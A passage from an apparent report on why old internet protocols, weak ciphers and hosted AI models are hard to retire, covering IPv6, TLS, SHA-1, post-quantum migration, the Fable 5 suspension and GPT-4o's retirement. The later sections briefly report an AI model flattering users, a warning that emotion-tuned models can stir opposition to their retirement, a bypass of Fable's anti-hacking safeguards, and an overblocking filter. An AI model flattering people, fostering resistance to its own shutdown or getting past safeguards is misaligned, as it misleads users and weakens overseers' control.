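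Trials that year by Google, Mozilla and Facebook found that undisguised TLS 1.3 connections failed more often than TLS 1.2 ones. The extra failures were a small percentage, but for a browser with a billion users, a failure rate of 1 per cent would leave ten million people unable to open some pages, and most of them would blame the browser.

The finished version of TLS 1.3 therefore imitates TLS 1.2 more closely. Its opening messages look like those of a TLS 1.2 connection resuming an earlier session. They include a session number that TLS 1.3 doesn't need and a message announcing a change of encryption that has no effect. With these changes, failures fell to about the level of TLS 1.2. The IETF published the protocol in August 2018, and Chrome and Firefox both released it in October. Designing it had taken more than four years, and the work on imitating TLS 1.2 took up a good part of the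 last year.

In RFC 9170, *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (2021), Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly argue more generally that an option nobody uses will stop working, because nothing breaks when a programmer gets it wrong. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the internet's engineers publish standards and advice.) One of their examples also comes from TLS. The field in which a browser sends the name of the website it is requesting has room for other kinds of name, but everyone has only ever sent one kind, and adding a second is no longer practical.

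Their main remedy is to use the options regularly. Where an option has no real use yet, software can send harmless, meaningless values in its place, a practice engineers call greasing. Chrome, for example, adds random values from a reserved set to the lists it sends at the start of a TLS connection. A correct server ignores them, and a faulty one fails at once, while its maker is still testing it and can fix it easily. Greasing checks only that other machines ignore what they don't recognise, so it can't guarantee that a new feature will get through, and a careless programmer could program a middlebox to accept just the reserved values. Encryption gives stronger protection, because a middlebox can't come to depend on a field it can't read. QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, encrypts almost everything except what routers need to deliver it.

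These remedies have to be in place early. Equipment already in use has the faults it shipped with, and, as with the unpatched copies of Log4j, some of it has nobody left to update it.

### The cut-over of 1983

IPv4 arrived quickly, in a change that nobody could repeat today. The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, originally used a protocol called NCP, which could not connect separate networks to each other. TCP/IP, of which IPv4 is one half, replaced it. In November 1981 Jon Postel, one of the network's leading engineers, published a plan that gave every site until 1 January 1983 to switch.

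During 1982, many ARPANET machines ran both NCP and its replacement, TCP/IP, and a few relayed mail and files between users of the two protocols. Some sites put off the switch, so the network's managers blocked NCP for one day in the middle of the year and two days in the autumn as a warning. In January 1983 they began blocking it permanently. A number of sites weren't ready and needed exemptions or were cut off for weeks, and the last of them took several months to switch.

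A common deadline avoids the model's threshold because nearly everyone switches to the new protocol at once, so nobody has to move early and alone. The network's managers could set a deadline because it had only a few hundred host computers, one government department paid for it, and the equipment that carried the traffic could reject the old protocol. Most users were also researchers who could tolerate a month of disruption.

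Internet engineers still coordinate smaller changes on a set date when a few organisations control most of the software involved. On 1 February 2019, the makers of the main DNS lookup software and several large operators stopped working around servers that mishandled a twenty-year-old DNS extension. Owners of faulty servers had had about a year's warning and a website where they could test them.

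### Fast changes and slow ones

RFC 5218, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (2008), published by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, compared protocols that spread with rivals that didn't. It concluded that early success depended less on technical quality than on meeting a real need and being useful to the first adopters before anyone else joined. It also found that protocols do best when the people who have to install them are the ones who benefit. IPv6 mostly fails that test, while address sharing passes easily because a household that buys a router gets the whole benefit the same day.

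RFC 8170, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (2017), advises designers who want to replace a protocol to first find out what is actually in use, including equipment that doesn't follow the standard. They should then work out who will bear the burden of the change and who will benefit, and find another incentive if those are different people. The plan should have stages, each with a measurable test and a fallback if it fails. One of the RFC's cases, explicit congestion notification, shows what happens without this preparation. The IETF standardised it in 2001 to let a busy router signal senders to slow down instead of discarding their data. Some firewalls dropped any message that used it and some home routers crashed, so operating-system makers left it switched off for more than a decade.

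The table compares four changes on the points that seem to matter most.

| Change | Who had to act | Could the new reach the old? | Gain for the first to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP to TCP/IP | A few hundred sites under one authority | Yes, through relays in 1982 | Small, but moving was compulsory |
| Unencrypted web pages to HTTPS | Millions of sites, pushed by a few browser makers | Yes | Immediate protection for a site's visitors |
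| TLS 1.2 to TLS 1.3 | Browser makers and large web hosts first | Yes | Faster connections |
| IPv4 to IPv6 | Tens of thousands of networks and their suppliers | Only by running both or translating | Small, unless short of addresses |

HTTPS, which wraps web pages in TLS, went from about 40 per cent of the pages Firefox loaded in late 2015 to about 80 per cent in early 2020. In *Why IPv6 Adoption is Stalled*, Sweetser attributes this to practical changes, not education. Free certificates removed the cost, search engines ranked encrypted sites higher, and browsers began marking unencrypted ones as "not secure". IPv6's supporters had meanwhile spent years on conferences and training. Sweetser is probably too hard on them, because a site that adopted HTTPS was better off even if no other site did, and no campaign could have given IPv6 that advantage.

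A few companies that control much of the infrastructure can also speed up the adoption of IPv6. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that 54 per cent of 5.3 million website hosts supported both IPv4 and IPv6 in August 2026, up from 41 per cent in January 2022. Much of the increase came from a few large hosting companies, which switched IPv6 on without their customers having to decide anything. A host's support is therefore weak evidence that the organisation behind the site is ready for IPv6. Buyers can press suppliers to adopt it too. According to a speaker at the meeting ARIN describes, US government agencies now reject bids from suppliers who can't show that they support IPv6.

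All these measures help the new protocol grow. Of the old protocols in the table, only NCP has disappeared, because the network's operators stopped carrying it. Browsers still open unencrypted pages, and most servers still accept TLS 1.2. An operator that refused IPv4 today would cut its customers off from the other 46 per cent of those website hosts (about 2.4 million) unless it paid for a translator, which would keep IPv4 in use.

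## How long weakened cryptography stays in use

Cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep messages secret or prove who signed them, have clearer dates than IPv4, which never became dangerous on a particular day. Researchers publish an attack, somebody later carries it out, and a standards body eventually tells people to stop using the algorithm. These dates make it easier to say how late a replacement is. Nobody can recall a published attack, so the only remedy is to replace the algorithm everywhere.

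### Five retirements

The table gives these dates for five well-known cases. They come from the attack papers and from notices by two standards bodies, the IETF and the US institute NIST. DES and RC4 encrypt data, MD5 and SHA-1 compute short fingerprints of files, and TLS 1.0 is the 1999 version of TLS.

| Algorithm | First serious attack | Practical break | Official retirement | Last significant use |
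|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1992, Biham and Shamir | June 1997, volunteers find a key by trial | May 2005, NIST withdraws the standard | Optional in Windows until September 2025 |
| MD5 | 1996, Dobbertin | August 2004, Wang and colleagues | March 2011, IETF rules it out for signatures | Still part of RADIUS, a network login protocol, in 2024 |
| SHA-1 | February 2005, Wang, Yin and Yu | February 2017, Stevens and colleagues | End of 2013 for US government signatures, end of 2030 for all uses | Web certificates until 2017, other uses continue |
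| RC4 | 2001, Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir | 2001 in Wi-Fi, July 2015 in TLS | February 2015, IETF bans it in TLS | Windows network logins, where Microsoft planned to turn it off by default in mid-2026 |
| TLS 1.0 | 2002, Möller and Vaudenay | September 2011, Duong and Rizzo | March 2021, IETF | About a quarter of popular websites still accepted it in 2025 |

DES, MD5 and TLS 1.0 were officially retired between six and a half and nine and a half years after they were broken in practice. Standards bodies acted sooner on SHA-1 signatures and RC4 in TLS, responding to theoretical attacks before anyone had demonstrated a full one. The exact gaps depend on what counts as a practical break. The volunteers who broke DES in 1997 needed thousands of computers and several months, but a year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found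 a key in 56 hours.

NIST could hardly withdraw DES in 1998, because it had no successor ready. In 1999 it reaffirmed the standard but recommended running DES three times with different keys, a method called Triple DES. It published the successor, AES, in 2001. Triple DES was a stopgap, but systems came to depend on it too. NIST allowed it for encryption until the end of 2023, and bank-card systems continued to use it after that.

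Even browser makers, who can switch off an old protocol with one update, sometimes have to turn it back on. Mozilla disabled TLS 1.0 in Firefox in March 2020 but reversed the change within weeks because some government websites with COVID information still needed it. Mozilla disabled the protocol again in June.

### SHA-1 on the web and in payment terminals

SHA-1 turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, or hash. A certificate authority signs the hash of a certificate, so if two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. An attacker who can construct such a pair, called a collision, can get an authority to sign a harmless certificate and then attach the signature to a fraudulent one.

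Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ computations. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, roughly two thousand times fewer. Nobody had publicly carried out a computation that large, but the margin of safety was shrinking. NIST told US agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, and later gave them until the end of 2013. In 2014 the great majority of encrypted sites still had SHA-1 certificates.

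The browser makers then got rid of SHA-1 certificates in little more than two years. Microsoft had announced in November 2013 that Windows would stop accepting them in 2017, and the CA/Browser Forum barred authorities from issuing new ones from 1 January 2016. In September 2014 Google added a penalty that began much earlier. Chrome would mark a site as less secure if its SHA-1 certificate was valid into 2017, then extend the warning to certificates with earlier expiry dates. A site owner who bought a three-year SHA-1 certificate would see a warning within months. By October 2016, SHA-1 accounted for 0.8 per cent of Firefox's encrypted connections, down from 3.5 per cent in May.

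On 23 February 2017, Marc Stevens and colleagues at the Dutch research institute CWI and at Google published the first real SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same hash. The work took about 2⁶³ computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 110 years on one graphics processor. Chrome had already stopped accepting public SHA-1 certificates, and Firefox finished disabling them on 24 February. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin carried out a more dangerous form of the attack, in which the attacker chooses how each file begins, using about $75,000 of rented computing. This mattered little on the web because both browsers had stopped accepting the certificates three years earlier.

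The main difficulty was machines that nobody could update. In late 2015 Facebook and Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, asked for an exception for old phones and computers that couldn't read certificates signed with the newer SHA-256. Cloudflare estimated that the cut-off would leave 37 million people without encrypted access. The Forum didn't adopt the proposal, but sites could keep using old certificates for these visitors until the certificates expired.

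In February 2016, after the ban on new certificates had taken effect, the payment company Worldpay told the browser makers that about 10,000 of its card terminals would stop working without new SHA-1 certificates. Mozilla allowed the certificate authority Symantec to issue a few. Other payment companies made similar requests, and the browser makers required them to publish the contents of each certificate in advance so that cryptographers could look for signs of a collision attack.

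Every such exception put other people at risk, because ordinary browsers would also accept the certificates. Symantec handled some old devices more safely. It asked browser makers to stop trusting one of its oldest root certificates (the certificates from which all others derive their authority), and then used that root to serve equipment that still trusted it. The old devices kept working, and up-to-date browsers would reject a certificate forged under that root. An organisation can do this only if it can separate its old devices from everyone else's, which is much easier with card terminals than with web visitors.

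### MD5 and the Flame malware

Wang and colleagues published MD5 collisions in August 2004. In December 2008 an international team that included Stevens used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate authority's certificate, which would have let them impersonate any encrypted website. The commercial authority they exploited stopped using MD5 almost immediately.

Microsoft overlooked its own Terminal Server Licensing Service, through which companies obtained licences for staff to use Windows remotely. The service automatically issued certificates signed with MD5. These were meant only for checking licences, but they derived their authority from a Microsoft root certificate that every Windows computer trusted.

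In May 2012 security researchers announced that they had discovered Flame, a program that had been spying on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had obtained a licensing certificate and used an MD5 collision to transfer Microsoft's signature to a forged certificate, dated February 2010, that could sign software. Once Flame had infected one computer in an office, it could pose as a Windows Update server and send neighbouring machines a copy of itself that appeared to come from Microsoft. Stevens found that the makers had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack.

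Microsoft revoked the certificates involved on 3 June 2012, nearly eight years after the first collision. Kaspersky, one of the companies that found Flame, estimated that the malware had infected about 1,000 computers, so the damage was small compared with WannaCry's. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame. Criminals were less likely to use such an attack, because it took rare expertise and phishing was cheaper. But the case also shows that low usage doesn't make a weak signature algorithm safe. Hardly anyone still signed certificates with MD5 by 2012, yet the attack needed only one forgotten service that did, because hundreds of millions of computers would still accept what it signed.

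### Replacing public-key methods

The largest cryptographic migration so far began before anyone could carry out the attack it guards against. Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key over an open line (key exchange) and lets one of them prove its identity (digital signatures). Nearly all deployed systems have relied on RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or on elliptic curves, which depend on a related problem. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, would solve both problems quickly.

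No publicly known quantum computer is large enough to break a 2,048-bit RSA key, but improvements in the method keep reducing the size required. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking one would take 20 million quantum bits. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to less than one million.

NIST began a public competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. The security of both depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody knows how to solve these problems efficiently with a quantum computer. Cryptographers call such methods post-quantum, although they run on ordinary computers.

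Key exchange has moved to post-quantum methods quickly. Just under 2 per cent of Cloudflare's TLS 1.3 connections used one in March 2024. By late October 2025, more than half of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare did. IPv6 took more than a decade to reach half of Google's users. A few browser makers and hosting companies made most of the change through software updates, and a browser that offers the new method can still use the old one with any server that lacks it. Most of these connections use a hybrid, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. There was some ossification here too, because the new keys make a browser's opening message too large for one packet and some servers couldn't handle a message split across two.

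The figure covers traffic at one large company, and connections inside hospitals or factories are probably well behind. Systems that still use TLS 1.2 also have to move to TLS 1.3 first, because the IETF decided not to add post-quantum methods to TLS 1.2.

The move to post-quantum signatures had barely started by October 2025. No certificate authority that browsers trust was issuing post-quantum certificates, so their share of public websites was effectively zero. One reason is the size of the signatures. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and opening a web page involves several. Valsorda (2026) wrote in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that ML-DSA was still "nowhere near as available" as the usual hybrid key exchange in December 2026.

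Signatures also gain little from a partial migration. With key exchange, two computers that both support ML-KEM protect their own traffic immediately, whatever other computers do. But Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root, every computer that still trusts that root is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. Running old and new systems side by side kept IPv4 in use with little harm to anyone, but doing the same with roots leaves the danger in place until somebody removes the old one.

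Governments and companies have set these target dates:

- From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use post-quantum algorithms, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Google's own target for its switch is 2029.
- The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* requires every US defence system to support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or face phase-out, and to use it by the end of 2031, with some exceptions.
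- A US executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to convert key exchange on their most important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031, and to finish everything by 2035, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Otto gives 2030 as the date for finishing. The more detailed account is probably right, with 2030 as the first of its stages.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their most important work by 1 January 2031.

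### Mosca's inequality

Whether such dates are early enough depends on how long the data must stay secret, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the condition in one line. Data are at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years the migration will take, and *z* is how many years remain until someone can break the old method.

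Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration will take 6 years, and a break is 12 years away. The clinic will finish migrating six years before the break, but some records will still be exposed because 10 + 6 = 16, which is more than 12. For example, a record sent in year 5 must stay secret until year 15, but an eavesdropper who kept a copy can read it from year 12. Records sent in the first two years are safe because they no longer need protection by the time of the break. Everything sent in the remaining four years of the migration (16 − 12) is exposed, and the clinic would have to finish migrating within two years to avoid this.

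If a discovery brings the break forward to year 5, the excess grows to 11 years. It covers all six years of the migration and the five years of traffic before today, which the clinic can no longer protect.

The formula's weak point is *z*, because nobody knows when a break will come, and a government that achieved one might keep it secret. The formula also applies only if somebody is recording the traffic, which is more likely for an embassy than for a dental practice.

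With a signature, *x* is usually close to zero because a forgery is useful only if somebody accepts it after the break, so most planners put key exchange first. But for long-lived equipment whose method of checking software updates can't change, the service life takes the place of *x*. If an electricity meter will stay in service for 20 years and a break is 12 years away, the meter is a bad purchase today, even if the buyer switches to a better model next year.

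### The disclosures of December 2026

Most earlier estimates of *z* concerned quantum computers. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Programmers therefore can't patch them as the Log4j team patched its library. NIST's post-quantum standards use different mathematics and are unaffected. The two companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, which may give defenders more time.

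Three days earlier, the NSA had told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include military and intelligence networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its press release, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency attributed part of the threat to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

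In a separate, calmer statement, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber director said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that both messages could be true if an attack works but few organisations could afford it, in which case it might spread as the method improves. Britain's cybersecurity centre kept to its existing timetable and advised most users to take a measured approach.

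None of these statements names the weakened algorithms. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, the most common size, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. In its technical advisory, the NSA tells operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, which include RSA and a larger curve, P-384, but not the 256-bit curves. Hurst, who has also worked on such migrations, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an omission doesn't mean that an algorithm is insecure.

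Hurst and Garrett have shown that the list alone proves little. Valsorda has some further evidence, because the advisory tolerates 2,048-bit RSA for some old systems even though, by the usual estimates, it is weaker than a sound 256-bit curve. But old systems also use RSA far more often, which could explain why the advisory tolerates it. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The uncertainty makes little difference to the main task, because Valsorda and Hurst both want organisations to adopt ML-KEM for key exchange now and to start moving signatures. It matters more for choosing a stopgap where ML-DSA isn't available yet.

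Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. That is very fast compared with the other cases in the table, but both companies run modern systems, employ many engineers and know what the weaknesses are. Most organisations are in a worse position. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes the NSA's steps, which start with an inventory of every algorithm in use and continue with new certificate authorities, reissued certificates and updated firmware. Some steps can begin at once, but completing them all would take months to years, and an operator can't issue new certificates before setting up the authorities that sign them.

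Post-quantum products are also in short supply. As of September 2026, only 16 had passed FIPS 140-3, the US government's test for cryptographic products. R Street Institute also worries that the word "immediate" could lead operators to install algorithms on equipment that can't handle them, causing outages.

The NSA was particularly concerned about new purchases. It warned that buyers who don't require post-quantum protection now could face "persistent vulnerabilities" and "costly hardware replacement" (quoted by Matishak and Martin). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, takes the warning to mean that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

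### Crypto-agility and its limits

Engineers try to make the next replacement easier through crypto-agility, which means building systems so that operators can change algorithms without redesigning the rest. Programs call a shared library to sign files, and a setting determines which algorithm it uses. Messages include a label naming the algorithm so the receiver can read them, and data formats allow for longer keys and signatures. Operators also keep an inventory of where each algorithm is used, so that they don't have to search for it the way organisations searched for Log4j after the Log4Shell vulnerability was disclosed.

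The replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, may need replacing too. In the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind both. It has no practical consequences for today's systems, and Valsorda finds it reassuring that AI companies have been attacking the new standards and found nothing worse. But Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. An organisation that spends five years building ML-KEM permanently into its products could then have to replace it.

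Cryptographic agility also creates risk, because a system that accepts many algorithms is only as safe as the weakest one an attacker can make it use. In 2015, researchers found that millions of web servers still accepted deliberately weak RSA keys, a leftover from the US export rules of the 1990s, and that an attacker intercepting the connection could trick some browsers into using them. The designers of TLS 1.3 responded to such problems by cutting the hundreds of permitted combinations of algorithms to five. Useful agility therefore includes the ability to remove algorithms as well as add them.

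Hurst also wants operators to practise using the replacement machinery in live systems, for much the same reason that browser makers grease protocols. To show what happens without practice, Hurst cites DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address directory. The White House gave federal agencies until December 2009 to adopt it, after a pilot and published guidance. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST's scans still found federal domains without signatures.

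Being able to switch algorithms quickly doesn't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded. If a clinic changes its algorithm tomorrow, an eavesdropper's copy of earlier messages will still be encrypted with the old one. The clinic can only limit the harm, for example by changing any passwords in those messages, but medical histories and the names of informants can't be changed.

Some hardware can't take a new algorithm either. A device may check its software updates with a key and a method fixed permanently in a chip, which prevents attackers from changing them but also prevents the manufacturer from doing so. Other devices lack the memory for larger keys. Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors to demonstrate how they would change the method a device uses to verify its firmware. If the change would require a new circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. For equipment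 already in place, the NSA advises identifying what can't be fixed and watching it closely. An operator can sometimes put a newer machine in front of an old device to encrypt its traffic, but the device will keep accepting updates signed with the old algorithm until somebody takes it out of service.

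## Withdrawing an AI model that runs on its developer's servers

A hosted AI model runs on servers its operator controls, so the operator can stop it without having to find old machines in hospitals and factories. A customer receives an access key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account. The customer's program sends the key, a question and the name of a model through an API, the channel a service offers to other programs. The operator's servers check the key, run the model and return the answer, so the customer never receives the model's weights.

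If the operator stops accepting requests for a model, every customer loses access at once, because none of them has a copy to run offline or reinstall. The operator checks every request itself, whereas revoking a web certificate works only if other people's browsers check for the revocation.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*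 (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards against its use in hacking.

The order relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and applied both inside the United States and abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it knew of no earlier case in which the US government had used these powers against a particular frontier model.

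CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic still switched both models off for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and covered even the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, so the shutdown took at most about seven hours.

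Anthropic could cut off everyone's access to the models within hours, but it couldn't cut off only the people named in the order. An access key identifies an account but doesn't show the user's citizenship.

Kahn quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the encryption rules of the 1990s, had generally failed. The comparison is weak here because the rules failed to contain the encryption program PGP once people abroad had copies of it, whereas no customer had a copy of Fable.

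Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed that a narrow weakness justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases of leading models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models if they use a transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints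 from users who found the returned model more restricted in coding and basic biology.

Another advantage of hosting is that Anthropic could add the filter without users having to install it or being able to refuse it. Car recalls and the Log4j fix helped only the owners and programmers who acted on them.

It is much less clear whether the government was right to order the suspension. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. If so, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could have switched to another model that evening. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models it tested, which makes its claim easier to check than the government's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026),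 said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That explains why the model came back but doesn't justify the original order.

Some critics thought the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". An operator can reverse a mistaken shutdown, though in this case customers lost access to the model for nineteen days.

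### How long a harm can go unnoticed

The seven hours measure only how quickly Anthropic acted once it had an order. Somebody first has to notice a problem, and somebody then has to decide that it justifies a shutdown. The total time a harmful model stays in use is

*T* = *n* + *d* + *a*

where *n* is the time to notice, *d* the time to decide and *a* the time to act. If attackers misuse a model for three weeks before anyone notices, officials take two days to decide and the shutdown takes seven hours, *T* is 559 hours. Cutting the shutdown to one hour would reduce the total by about 1 per cent.

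Three weeks is a realistic figure for *n*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys while breaking into companies, then used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A stolen key makes the misuse harder to spot because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show how long detection usually takes. It found no hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the period.

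A fault may be discovered much sooner if ordinary users can see it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter people. Users noticed the flattery in their own conversations, but they could not have noticed a stranger using the same model to break into a shop's computers.

In the Fable case, the warning came from outside researchers who were looking for a weakness. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a case in which bypassing the safeguards had led to harm. The suspension therefore gives no evidence about how quickly anyone would have noticed a real attack.

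### The retirement of GPT-4o

A hosted model can be hard to withdraw when customers depend on it, even though they hold no copy. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

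Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. About 13 per cent described a practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as using it as a partner in a creative business, and about 27 per cent an emotional attachment to it.

OpenAI's second attempt was more gradual. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so on schedule. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model in 2025 because some customers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models. Organisations could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

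OpenAI reported that by then only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day. The share was higher among people who could choose it, since free users no longer had the option. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent probably still meant hundreds of thousands of people.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found the most activity around the second removal, in February. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 per cent cited the lack of an adequate replacement. All the posts Wu collected came from only 6,270 accounts, and Lai's sample came from 381, so both studies describe a committed minority better than they describe ChatGPT's users in general.

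Opposition from a committed minority of users can still be a problem if the model is unsafe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o's users delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months.

Six months is short compared with the decades IPv4 has remained in use since its replacement was planned. People who stop using GPT-4o can still reach everyone they could before, so they don't have to wait for other users to switch first. OpenAI was also paying to run the model and could stop whenever it was willing to accept the complaints.

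### Papers that outlive their models

A published experiment can be repeated exactly only with the model it used. If a medical paper reports how well GPT-4 read a set of scans, another team needs GPT-4 to repeat the test. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how often exact repeats will become impossible. They used an AI system to find the models named in the abstracts of biomedical papers, then looked up when each of the 50 most common models had retired or was due to retire.

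This gave 8,931 mentions of a model in 5,242 papers. In 41.6 per cent of the mentions, the model's retirement date was no later than two years after the paper's publication. In 256 cases, the model had already been retired by the day of publication. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was particularly affected, as 57 of the 172 papers that mentioned it appeared after Anthropic had retired it. Among models with a known retirement date, the average gap between publication and retirement was about eighteen months.

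The 41.6 per cent share could rise. Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o as active because programs could still reach it through OpenAI's API, but researchers who had used it in the ChatGPT app lost it in February. An operator can also change a model without changing its name, which the study could not detect. But few teams repeat a published experiment exactly, so the practical loss is probably smaller than the share suggests. For work that others must be able to check years later, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using models with public weights and storing the weights with the paper.

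Fable 5 was relatively easy to switch off because customers had had only three days to build on it and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Even so, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for programs that called Fable automatically. Officials would find it much harder to decide whether to withdraw a model that hospitals had used for two years.

### Copies on other people's servers

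Some hosted models run on computers that their developer doesn't control. Anthropic also supplies its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers there got Fable back later than Anthropic's own customers did. During the suspension, Greenberg Traurig told companies to check whether any outside provider was still passing requests to the suspended models. There is no public sign that any provider was doing so, but each additional partner is another company that must act before a recall is complete.

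Classified government networks are a stronger exception. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because officials feared the company might interfere with its models during military operations. Anthropic replied in an April court filing that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon used a model after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In an earlier declaration, quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic executive Ramasamy said its staff could not log into a military system to disable a model. Even updates needed approval from the government and its cloud provider.

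Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it could interfere with these models. But S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government's lawyer did not dispute the denial at a hearing, even though the government had an interest in doing so. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in one of the models, it would have to ask the Pentagon to switch that model off.

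Stolen weights would be worse, because a thief has no reason to cooperate and can run the model without an access key that the operator could cancel. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of Fable 5 or GPT-4o. The nearest known case is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

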